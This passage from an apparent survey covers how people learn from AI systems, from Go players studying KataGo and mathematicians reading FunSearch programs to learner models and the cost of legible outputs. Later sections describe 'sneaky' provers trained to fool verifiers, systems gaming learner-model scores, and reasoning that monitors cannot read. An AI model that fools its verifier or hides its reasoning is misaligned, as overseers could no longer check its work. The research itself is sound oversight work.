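These checks make it unlikely that exact copying explains the whole gain. Players may still have copied more loosely, by picking up a kind of move and using it wherever it seemed to fit, which would also count as using an idea on new cases. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match a program's choices, which suggests that copying of some kind contributed.

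*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effects on elite players, describes a natural experiment suggesting that access to the programs caused the improvement. Korean players who had no access to the new software while in the army did not improve significantly, but their peers with access did. Military service may have affected their play in other ways, such as by leaving less time for practice. The review also describes a study that dates the improvement to the release of a free program in early 2017. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years, then levelled off.

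This plateau matters for open-ended systems because professionals stopped improving while they still had much to learn from the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no person has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human player would score, on average, about one point in 1,600 games against AlphaGo Zero.

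The programs also gave no explanations for their moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, says AlphaGo meets only Michie's weak criterion because it offers no hypothesis for people to study. Professionals drew their own lessons by comparing their moves with a program's. They could do this because they already had the concepts and patience to work out why a move was good, which a beginner would lack.

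### A gap that strong play concealed

People who learn from a strong program may still miss serious weaknesses in it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, which taught it to exploit KataGo. The attackers were trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. One attacker still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move.

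Amateurs can beat the attackers at Go. The most successful attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group, which KataGo fails to protect in time. An earlier attacker got KataGo to pass too soon when KataGo played without search. Training KataGo against the ring attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues report that human experts can also learn the ring attack and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo this way in 2023.

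Professionals had studied KataGo and similar programs for years and improved their play, but this did not reveal the weakness, because a program can win by playing normally without entering such positions. Overseers who had learned everything KataGo's play showed could have wrongly certified it as safe against any human opponent. Shin and colleagues' index relies on KataGo to judge every move, so it has the same weakness in principle, but such positions are probably too rare in professional games to affect their results.

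The attack also shows that a narrow test of learning can be misleading. Someone who studied only the ring attack would go from losing every game against KataGo to winning nearly all of them, without playing any better against people.

### What experts and beginners gained

The experts in these studies learned from examples alone. The grandmasters received solutions without explanations, and Go professionals worked from the programs' moves and estimates. Beginners needed a rule in words or symbols, and a badly chosen rule made them perform worse. Because the two groups faced different tasks, we can't tell from these studies whether expertise explains the difference. Schut and colleagues chose top players because they suspected only experts at the frontier could acquire such ideas, and they expect that other people might need a different teaching method.

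Expertise can also hinder learning. Shin and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts failed to adopt a better but unfamiliar option when a familiar one had worked before. *Computers and chess masters* reports that younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones, perhaps because they had fewer habits to unlearn or spent more time with the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that amateurs, not just professionals, improved noticeably.

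It is less clear that such gains last when people pass them on. Brinkmann and colleagues ran an online experiment in which each participant solved a planning problem after seeing the previous person's solution. In some chains, an algorithm took one person's place. This helped the next person do better, but the advantage soon disappeared down the chain because people tended to return to solutions that came naturally to them. Professional Go players preserve discoveries through records, teachers and daily use of Go programs, which the participants did not have.

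Studies of newer systems, such as the drone-racing experiment, have so far tested how well people learn familiar material more than how well they learn a machine's discoveries. A study of four grandmasters can show that people can learn a machine's ideas, but not how often they do, which ideas are easiest to learn, or whether the players would still use them a year later.

### Programs that mathematicians could read

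People have used a discovery made by FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, to make another. FunSearch writes its results as short programs, whereas the AlphaZero study had to extract ideas from inside a network. A language model proposes variations on the best programs so far, a computer runs and scores them, and the cycle repeats.

One of the problems FunSearch worked on was finding the largest possible *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, in which a player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without forming a set. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set previously known had 496. FunSearch found one with 512.

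FunSearch searched for programs that gave every point a priority, rather than searching through lists of points directly. A fixed procedure then added points in that order whenever the rules allowed. From a list of 512 points, mathematicians would have learned that a larger set existed but little about its structure, whereas a program contains a rule for building the set.

This helped the team with a related problem, finding certain combinatorial objects from which one can build large cap sets in very high dimensions. When they read a successful program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group made no difference. They then narrowed the search to the far smaller set of objects with this kind of symmetry and found larger ones. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly as C<sup>n</sup> for some constant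 C, and this work raised the best lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202, still far below the proven upper bound of 2.756.

FunSearch's programs for packing items into bins were also readable. A standard method puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. One of FunSearch's programs does this only if the item fits very tightly. Otherwise it picks a bin where more space will be left, which avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. A warehouse manager could follow this rule without running the program.

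The mathematicians in the cap-set case showed several signs of understanding that a quiz would test only indirectly. They recognised a pattern that nobody had pointed out to them, saw what followed from it and used it on a harder case. But they were specialists who had chosen the problem and designed the form of the programs, and the team did not measure how much mathematicians learned from readable programs compared with bare lists of points. The language model in FunSearch also wrote only the part of each program that sets priorities, which was short enough for a person to read in full.

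## Computer models of human learners as a measure of learnability

Testing artifacts on people takes a long time. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study had five hours for three or four of AlphaZero's ideas. At that pace, having just one person try each of 1,000 artifacts would take at least 1,250 hours. An open-ended system might produce the next 1,000 within a day.

A *learner model* is a program that stands in for a human learner and estimates how much a person would learn from an artifact. The system could run this model on everything it produced, so people would only have to test a sample.

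The model has to estimate *learning gain*, which is how much better people do after studying the artifact, rather than how much they will like it. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compares language models' scores for several types of feedback with the ratings that learners gave. Even accurate predictions of ratings would not be enough, because ratings can be high when learning gains are not, as happened with the language models' explanations in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*.

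### How a learner model would score an artifact

Suppose that the artifact is one of FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins. The learner model first answers 50 questions about where to put an item and gets 20 right. It then reads the rule, answers 50 new questions of similar difficulty and gets 34 right. Its gain is

(score after) − (score before) = 34/50 − 20/50 = 0.28.

The second set of questions has to be new, because otherwise a program could do well just by storing answers to the first set.

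Some of this gain may come from practice with the questions. To find out how much, researchers who test people need a control group, but researchers who test a program can copy it. One copy reads the rule, and the other reads an unrelated text of the same length. If the second copy goes from 20 right answers to 24, practice accounts for 0.08 of the gain and the rule for the remaining 0.20.

Copies can also show whether earlier artifacts help with later ones, as the learnability condition requires. One copy studies artifacts 1 to 10 in order, while another studies only artifact 10. If the first copy scores higher on questions about artifact 10, the earlier artifacts helped.

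These scores are informative about people only if the program learns roughly as people do. Researchers have tried several ways of building such a program, mostly for teaching.

### Knowledge tracing

*Knowledge Tracing* (2022), a survey, dates the first Bayesian version of this method to a 1994 paper by Corbett and Anderson. *Bayesian knowledge tracing* estimates whether a student has mastered a skill, such as adding fractions, from their answers to practice questions. It assumes that the student has either learned the skill or not. It uses four probabilities:

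- P(L), that the student has already learned the skill
- P(T), that a student who hasn't learned it does so after one practice question
- P(S), that a student who has learned it slips and answers wrongly
- P(G), that a student who hasn't learned it guesses the right answer

After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that the student had already learned the skill:

P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − P(S)) / [P(L)(1 − P(S)) + (1 − P(L))P(G)].

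Suppose that P(L) is 0.30, P(S) is 0.10, P(G) is 0.20 and P(T) is 0.15. The result is

0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

The student may also have learned something from the question itself, so the program adds the chance of that:

0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15 ≈ 0.71.

If the student had answered wrongly, the same steps would have given about 0.19.

Only the last part of the rise in the program's estimate, from 0.66 to 0.71, is learning. The estimate first rose from 0.30 to 0.66 because the correct answer was evidence that the student already had the skill, so crediting the whole rise to the lesson would greatly overstate its effect. The expected gain has to be calculated without using the student's answer. One practice question raises the chance of mastery from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.405, which raises the expected score on a later question from 0.41 to about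 0.48, a gain of 7 percentage points.

The standard version also assumes that students never forget. *StanBKT* (2026) describes a version with a fifth probability, P(F), that a student loses the skill between questions. If P(F) is 0.05, the estimate after one correct answer is 0.68 instead of 0.71. Forgetting matters more in the long run, because with these numbers the chance of mastery settles at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, however much the student practises. A learner model without forgetting would overestimate how many artifacts people can keep in mind.

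*pyBKT* (2021), a software library for knowledge tracing, estimates these probabilities from records of which questions students got right. Such records exist for school algebra but not for a discovery an AI system has just made. Knowledge tracing also doesn't take account of what a lesson contains, so a clear explanation and a muddled one get the same learning probability, P(T), until students' answers show a difference. It can help researchers analyse a trial on people, but it can't predict the outcome for a new artifact.

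### Machine teaching

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows the answer can convey it to a learner with as few examples as possible. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) defines the *teaching dimension* as the smallest number of training examples needed to teach a given target to a given learner.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) uses a standard example, learning a threshold. Suppose a chemical has 1,000 possible doses, and doses up to number 650 are safe while the rest are unsafe. A learner who can ask about any dose would start in the middle and halve the range with each answer. This binary search takes about ten questions, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. A learner shown labelled doses in random order would need 667 of them, on average, to see both 650 and 651. A teacher who knows the threshold can show just those two labelled doses, and only one threshold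 fits them. Two examples would also be enough for a million doses, where binary search would take about 20 questions.

The teaching dimension could serve as a measure of learnability, since a low number means that a few well-chosen examples are enough to teach an idea. But the number depends on the learner. Early work assumed a learner who keeps every possibility that fits the examples, whereas many common algorithms settle on one. An algorithm that always puts the threshold halfway between the closest safe and unsafe examples could learn the right answer from doses 600 and 701. The learner who keeps every possibility would still have 101 possible thresholds.

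*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) suggests that its theory could be used to design the best lessons for a human student, given a psychological model of that student. It adds that an attacker could use the same mathematics to mislead a learning system with carefully chosen examples.

To apply the theory, we have to know which possibilities the student is considering. Two doses are enough only because the learner already knows that there is a single threshold. A person who thinks there might be several safe ranges would need many more examples. If a machine's idea is so new that people don't consider it, no number of examples would lead them to it unless something first made them think of it. Nobody knows whether the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study, who saw only a few positions per concept, saw enough.

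### Predicting human moves in chess

Chess records contain millions of decisions by players of known strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) used such records to build Maia, a neural network based on AlphaZero's design. Maia is trained to predict the move a person would play, even a weak one, and it doesn't search ahead. It has separate versions trained on players of different ratings.

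The versions predicted between 46% and just over 52% of human moves. The lowest figure came from using the version for players rated 1900 to predict the moves of players rated 1100, and it still equalled the best result that any of the ordinary chess engines tested achieved at any skill level. Each version did best on players close to its own rating and steadily worse on players further from it. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the separate versions with one network that takes both players' ratings into account. It was more accurate than the 1100 and 1900 versions for almost every combination of ratings.

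Maia could help judge whether a chess idea is new to a certain group. If it gives a player rated 1500 a 40% chance of finding the move, that player has little to learn from it. If the chance is 1% at 1500 and 30% at 1900, players probably pick up the idea as they improve. But Maia doesn't show how they learn it or whether a particular lesson would help them learn it faster. It is also least reliable for moves that people rarely play, which include many of a superhuman program's best ideas.

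### Language models as simulated students

A language model can read an artifact in almost any field and answer questions about it, which makes it the most flexible candidate for a learner model. However, it can often answer those questions correctly without reading the artifact.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a *competence paradox*, in which developers train models to be good at nearly everything and then ask them to behave like someone less capable. A model can't drop a method it has learned, so the method still influences its answers when it plays a beginner.

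Yuan and colleagues want simulated students to have consistent gaps. For example, a child might add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. A good simulation of this child would also turn 1/4 + 1/4 into 2/8, by following the same rule and not at random, and would still multiply fractions correctly if the child can. Yuan and colleagues also distinguish simulating a student's performance at one moment from simulating how the student changes. A learner model needs to simulate change, but most tests so far have covered performance at one moment.

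*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the difficulty of exam questions for real students with estimates from 21 language models. The four sets of questions came from medical licensing, English reading and American college admission tests. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 would mean that a model put the questions in the same order as the students' results did and 0 would mean no relationship. It was 0.41 for mathematics but only 0.13 for medicine. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34.

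The questions that were hard for the models differed from those that were hard for people. Of the third of the medical questions that people got wrong most often, 70.4% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 97.6% of the college reading and writing questions right without that instruction and 97.8% with it.

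Some results are more encouraging. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) cites a study in which estimates of question difficulty based on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched those based on answers from 50 students. However, it points out that such studies report only overall correlations and don't check whether a model performs like students in a particular school year, or whether instructions shift its ability predictably.

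In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used online chats between human tutors and middle-school students about mathematics problems. A model read each chat up to a certain point and wrote the student's next message. When the real student had made a mistake in that message, models given only instructions made the same mistake 1–3% of the time. Smaller models trained on real chats did so 5–8% of the time. Even a model given a summary of how the student behaved in the same chat did so only 19% of the time.

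The instructed models mostly gave correct answers, and their messages were too long. One instructed model averaged 11 words per message, compared with four for the real students, while a trained model averaged only two. All the models wrote in much the same way whichever student they were simulating, although some of the real students were talkative and others seemed to have given up. No model can predict a student's next words perfectly, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know the best possible score. Still, a simulated student that rarely has the real student's misconception can't show whether an explanation would clear it up.

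**Responding to advice.** In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to imitate 60 individuals: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained one model each for chess, English and mathematics on records from many students, then adapted a copy to each person. They measured how well each simulator matched the person's own responses, and how often it gave the correct response after reading a tutor's advice about a mistake. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

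| Subject | Matches the person: GPT-5.4 | Matches the person: trained simulator | Corrects after advice: GPT-5.4 | Corrects after advice: trained simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

In chess, Maia-2 scored 0.454 for matching the players but only 0.272 for correcting mistakes, because it can't read advice. Training on a person's own records made a large difference in chess, which had 1,000 training records per player, but a small difference in the other two subjects, which had far fewer.

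The scores for responding to advice are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues compared the simulator's new response with the correct one, not with what the real student did next. A simulator that always took the tutor's advice would score 1, although real students often misunderstand or ignore advice. A simulator with a high score may therefore be much more teachable than the student it represents, and would then overestimate what people can learn.

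Yang and colleagues also used a simulator to train a chess tutor, rewarding the tutor when the simulator found a better move after reading the tutor's explanation. Competitive players judged 90.5% of this tutor's replies to be free of seriously misleading errors, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor before this training and 71.6% for one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The best tutor's reward also included checks on whether it described the board correctly and taught in the intended style, so the improvement may not be due to the simulator alone. The study did not measure whether the tutor improved anyone's chess.

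*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) had two language models work through problems in 30 tutoring programs, with feedback on every step, and compared them with 192 people who had used the same programs. The models' average error rates fell in much the same way as people's. But Weitekamp and colleagues doubt that the models learned any mathematics. The feedback was kept in the models' instructions and did not permanently change the models, whose training had already included more mathematics problems than a person solves in a lifetime. The researchers suspect the feedback mainly showed the models where on the screen to enter each answer.

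Such a program would get a positive score on the test described earlier without having learned anything from the artifact. A control copy would reveal the problem only if it received the same help with the layout.

### Why small networks and people may find different things hard

Another option is to train a small network from scratch on an artifact and see how quickly it learns. This avoids using a student model that has already learned the answers, and it takes little compute. Schut and colleagues' filter for teachable concepts worked this way with an earlier version of AlphaZero, and some researchers use small verifiers in place of people to judge whether a solution is legible. But artifacts that are easy for a small network to learn may be hard for a person, and vice versa.

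People start with a great deal of knowledge. If someone tells them to answer yes whenever a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, they can do so at once, because they know how to count and what an odd number is. A small network usually has to find the rule from examples, which is hard because changing any one digit reverses the answer, so a network that uses only 49 of the digits does no better than chance. Small networks often fail to learn such rules even from a very large number of examples.

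Networks also get far more practice than people. Weitekamp and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning agents needed tens of thousands of examples to succeed at tasks from tutoring programs, whereas the people in their own data solved at most about ten problems per topic. If a network trained on a million labelled photographs learns to distinguish 1,000 species of moth, the photographs contain enough information to tell them apart, but a person looking at one every five seconds would need almost 1,400 hours just to see them all.

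Working memory also limits people more than networks. A person can hardly apply a rule with 30 interacting conditions without writing it down, whereas a network takes in all 30 at once. A network may also rely on faint patterns in the data that people can't see or put into words. But a small network that learns one artifact after another tends to forget the earlier ones, often much more completely than a person would.

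These differences can lead to two kinds of error. A learner model may reject an artifact that people could learn, which wastes something useful, or approve one that they can't, which defeats the purpose of the human-learnability requirement. For language models, Li and colleagues' results suggest that the second error would be much more common. The models solved many of the questions that people found hardest. Two of the four question sets had no easy questions that most models got wrong, and in the other two the proportion was at most 1.3%.

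Developers could require several learner models to agree before approving an artifact, but agreement between language models would be weak evidence about people. Li and colleagues found that the models' estimates of difficulty were closer to one another than to the students' results. A mix of quite different programs, such as a small network and a language model trained on real students' answers, would probably share fewer mistakes.

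### What validation would require

A learner model is valid for this purpose if its predicted gains match those of people who study the same artifacts. Human-looking answers are not enough, as a study outside education shows. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate 59,508 real people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of influencing attitudes and behaviour towards climate change. The language models' answers were wrong by an average of 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 to 24 points of two simple statistical models fitted to human data. But their estimates of how much each intervention had changed people's answers were wrong by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the simple models.

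Li and Ji also gave the language models examples of similar people. This made the simulated answers more realistic but the estimated effects worse in eight cases out of nine. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10. Part of the reason was that the models relied too much on attitudes to predict behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 in people but 0.39 in one model's answers. A learner model might similarly predict that people who like an explanation have learned from it. The study used small models and did not involve teaching, but learning gain is also a difference between two conditions, so the same problem could arise.

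*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated answers to *surrogate endpoints* in medicine, which are quick measurements that stand in for the outcome doctors care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Before relying on one, doctors need evidence that treatments that change the measurement also change the outcome. For a learner model, that evidence would come from trials in which people and the model study the same artifacts.

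Suppose people's gains typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points. With 25 people per artifact, the uncertainty in the average gain is 20/√25 = 4 points. Comparing them with 25 others who don't study the artifact raises the uncertainty to nearly 6 points. Repeating this for 40 artifacts, with new people each time, would take 2,000 people. Each person could study several artifacts, but earlier ones might affect what they learn from later ones.

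Large trials with human learners are possible. *StudentBench* (2026) measured the gains of 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Participants worked with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor, and took a test before and after. On average, AI and human tutoring led to equivalent gains. Researchers could test whether a learner model predicts these results, but success would show only that the model works for familiar exam material.

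A learner model has to predict the sizes of people's gains, at least near the threshold for approval, as well as the order of the artifacts. Suppose that a model predicts gains of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 for three artifacts, and people gain 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02. The order is correct, but relying on the model would mean approving three artifacts that taught people almost nothing. The model should also do better than a simple formula based on, say, an artifact's length and people's earlier test scores, since simple formulas did better in Li and Ji's study.

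The artifacts in the trial should differ from those used to build the learner model, because an open-ended system keeps producing things unlike what it has already made. If researchers choose the test artifacts at random from the same collection, many will closely resemble ones the model was fitted to. A stricter test would fit the model to the first 500 artifacts and test it on the next 500, then repeat this as the system continues. Yang and colleagues tested their simulators on new material, but it came from the same students and subject as the training records. The original Maia was less accurate for players with a different rating than those it was trained on. Trials would also have to include artifacts from a system rewarded for high scores from the learner model, since such a system may find ways to raise the score that don't help people.

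A model of human learners needs separate tests for people with different levels of expertise, because a lesson that helps beginners may do nothing for experts. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024), a language model predicted that beginners would score higher on a test after studying worked examples than after solving problems themselves, and that more experienced learners would do about equally well with either. This agrees with a well-known finding in education research. The teaching materials were new, so the model was not just repeating earlier results for the same lessons. But it may have learned the general pattern from descriptions of earlier studies, and no such descriptions exist for a discovery that nobody has taught before.

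Experts are also scarce. Testing a learner model on one artifact, with 25 people studying it and 25 in a control group, would take every active researcher in a branch of mathematics that has 50.

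## What the requirement costs in capability

Once developers can estimate how much people learn from an artifact, they have to decide how much learning to demand. The more they demand, the more likely they are to reject the most useful artifact. The trade-off is an optimisation problem with a constraint:

maximise V(x) such that G(x) ≥ g.

V(x) is the value of artifact x, G(x) is the learning gain of people who study it, and g is the smallest gain the developers will accept. The capability lost to the requirement is the share of value the developers give up compared with having no minimum.

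Suppose a system has found three heat pump designs, which cut energy use by 10%, 8% and 5%. Engineers can answer one more test question than before after studying the 10% design, three more after studying the 8% design, and five more after studying the 5% design.

| Smallest gain accepted | Best design allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% saving | nothing |
| 2 | 8% saving | 20% of the value |
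| 4 | 5% saving | 50% of the value |

A minimum of 1 would also sacrifice no capability, because the 10% design already meets it. Raising the minimum can never reduce the capability lost, and with a minimum of 6 the developers would have no qualifying design until the system found another.

Training methods often use a bonus instead of a strict minimum, so that the system maximises V(x) + w × G(x) for some weight w. In the example, the system chooses the 10% design if w is below 1, the 8% design if w is between 1 and 1.5, and the 5% design if w is higher. But if the middle design saved only 7%, no weight would make the system choose it, and the choice would switch from the 10% design to the 5% design at w = 1.25. Developers who wanted a gain of 3 would then end up with the 5% design and lose half the value, whereas with a strict minimum they would lose only 30%.

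Losses can also compound, because an open-ended system builds new artifacts on old ones. If each generation of designs improves on the last by 10% without the requirement and by 8% with it, after 50 generations the unrestricted designs will be 117 times as good as the first and the restricted ones 47 times as good, a shortfall of 60%.

However, the formula leaves out what people do with what they learn. The mathematicians who read FunSearch's programs noticed a symmetry, narrowed the search and found larger objects than before. An unreadable program with a slightly better score might not have helped them do this. A requirement that reduces capability at each step could therefore increase it later, though one case can't show how often that happens.

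### Prover-verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses on grade-school math problems when its solutions must be legible. They began by rewarding a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than the solutions the model had written before this training.

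Prover-verifier training adds a second, much smaller model. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training as the prover. The two models then train in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
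2. The prover trains against that verifier. Its instructions tell it, at random, to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. The next round starts again with fresh copies of both models. The new verifier's examples include the latest sneaky solutions, so old tricks are less likely to work.

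The details of the reward affect how much capability is lost. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions to a problem scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2. The average is 0.5, so the scores relative to the average are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. A solution that scores above average earns its relative score if it suits the prover's role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. If the first and third solutions are correct, the helpful prover's rewards are 2.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct but unconvincing third solution therefore earns less than the incorrect but fairly convincing second one.

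Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because it worked better in training than one that put correctness first. They suspect that with the alternative, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate attackers to write wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones, and the attackers generally needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack on a verifier from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

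To test whether solutions that a small model can follow are also easier for people to follow, the team showed solutions to 75 paid reviewers, who had 45 seconds for each. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their judgements. Four did no better than chance, so the researchers excluded them. Over the rounds of training, the others judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and it solved many more problems.

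The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. Reviewers seemed to judge them less accurately as training went on, but this result comes from a pilot with 10 people, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the result.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee put their accuracies at 60% and 80%, so the legible model got twice as many problems wrong. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

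The paper also explains why its experiment may overstate the loss in accuracy from training for legibility. The prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to justify it, so training for legibility may have limited its reasoning. The comparison also used only one version of the correctness-only model. Stopping that model's training earlier would have made it less accurate but more legible, and the gap would have been smaller. The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single model with different instructions, and the sneaky training may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell at the end of each round.

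The method's results depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and the solutions poor. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Better settings might have fixed both problems. If not, the method may work only when the verifier is neither too weak nor too strong, and people can't adjust how far a system is ahead of them.

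The experiment also measured whether reviewers could judge a solution, not whether they learned from it. The tax is therefore the capability lost by making solutions to easy problems legible. Requiring a minimum learning gain could reduce capability by more or less.

### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested dividing the work between two models, and Kim and Lee did so. They trained a solver only to get answers right, left it unchanged after that, and used a translator to restate each of its solutions for a small verifier. In the heat pump example, a good explanation might raise the 10% design's gain from 1 to 4. Meeting a minimum of 4 would then require only the extra work of translation.

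The translator also has two roles. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer and argue for it convincingly. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it. As in the older method, the verifier trains on the results of each round.

The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right. After translation, 56.9% were right, a difference of about one problem. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, in which one model must be both correct and convincing, got 22.3%.

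That gap of almost 35 percentage points is much larger than the 20 points Kim and Lee report for the original experiment, so it probably doesn't measure the legibility tax alone. In their version of the older method, the prover had to write its proof without first working out the answer, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of its poor results. Their experiment is good evidence that translation preserved the solver's accuracy, but weaker evidence of how much accuracy the older method must lose.

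The models were also weak. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the solver failed on 43% of grade-school problems. Kim and Lee report that translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no tests with people, so their results don't show whether people would find the translations easier to check.

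In this experiment, *faithful* means only that the translation ends in the solver's answer. Its reasoning may be quite different from the solver's. This may not matter for a sum. But an explanation of a program could agree with the program's main result and leave out a rare case in which the program behaves differently. People who learned from the explanation would misunderstand the program.

The reward has a further weakness when the solver is wrong. A faithful translation can then only defend a mistake, so Kim and Lee penalise the translator for a more convincing defence than average. They compare four translations at a time on a scale where none can be more than about 1.7 above average, so this penalty is at most about 1.7 points. But the translator loses 2 points if its defence is unconvincing or if it changes the answer. It therefore still does best by making the wrong answer look fairly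 plausible, and only the verifier's training works against this.

### What readable reasoning costs

Reasoning language models write a *chain of thought*, a working text that leads up to the answer. In open-ended systems built on such models, overseers can use this text to learn why the system produced an artifact. If models reason better in a form that people can't follow, keeping the text readable also limits their capability.

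Some evidence suggests that requiring understandable output reduces capability. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. They compared four kinds of training text: raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of that reasoning, explanations written afterwards, and correct steps generated by an algorithm. Raw reasoning gave the best accuracy in three of the four models. But when 100 people rated the texts, 25 for each kind, raw reasoning scored lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5. The algorithm's steps scored between 4.5 and 4.9 but were among the worst training material. Raw reasoning also tends to be long, so the models may have benefited from the extra information and not from anything that made it hard to read.

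In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and measured how well they could finish the tasks. The most accurate reasoning models and the most efficient ones wrote some of the least helpful text. This may not hold for human readers, and because the 12 models differ in many ways besides readability, the result doesn't show that making one of them clearer would make it less accurate. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) reports a more direct effect, in which requiring a model to think in a particular language lowers its accuracy.

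Other evidence suggests that unreadable reasoning often brings no benefit. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested 14 models and found that R1 and some others mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply when the models could use only the legible parts, which suggested that they were using the nonsense. But across many attempts at the same questions, there was no real correlation between illegible reasoning and correct answers.

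*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (CoT stands for chain of thought), a research note on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the R1 test on another company's servers. In the original run, a language model rated about 20% of the texts as highly illegible, and R1 got 37% of the answers fully right. In the new run, none of the texts were highly illegible, and R1 got 41% right. On the questions that had produced the worst nonsense, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The researcher behind the original tests, who posts as Jozdien, accepted that a bad set-up had contaminated his results. He pointed out that a model might still make some use of text that people can't monitor, even if readable text would work better.

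*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training methods that made models highly accurate but also led them to write meaningless words. Their texts usually still contained a short, legible solution, so the models had probably not learned a hidden code.

Shorter reasoning takes less computing power, but a short text can be easy to follow and still leave out most of the reasoning behind the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures both legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning.

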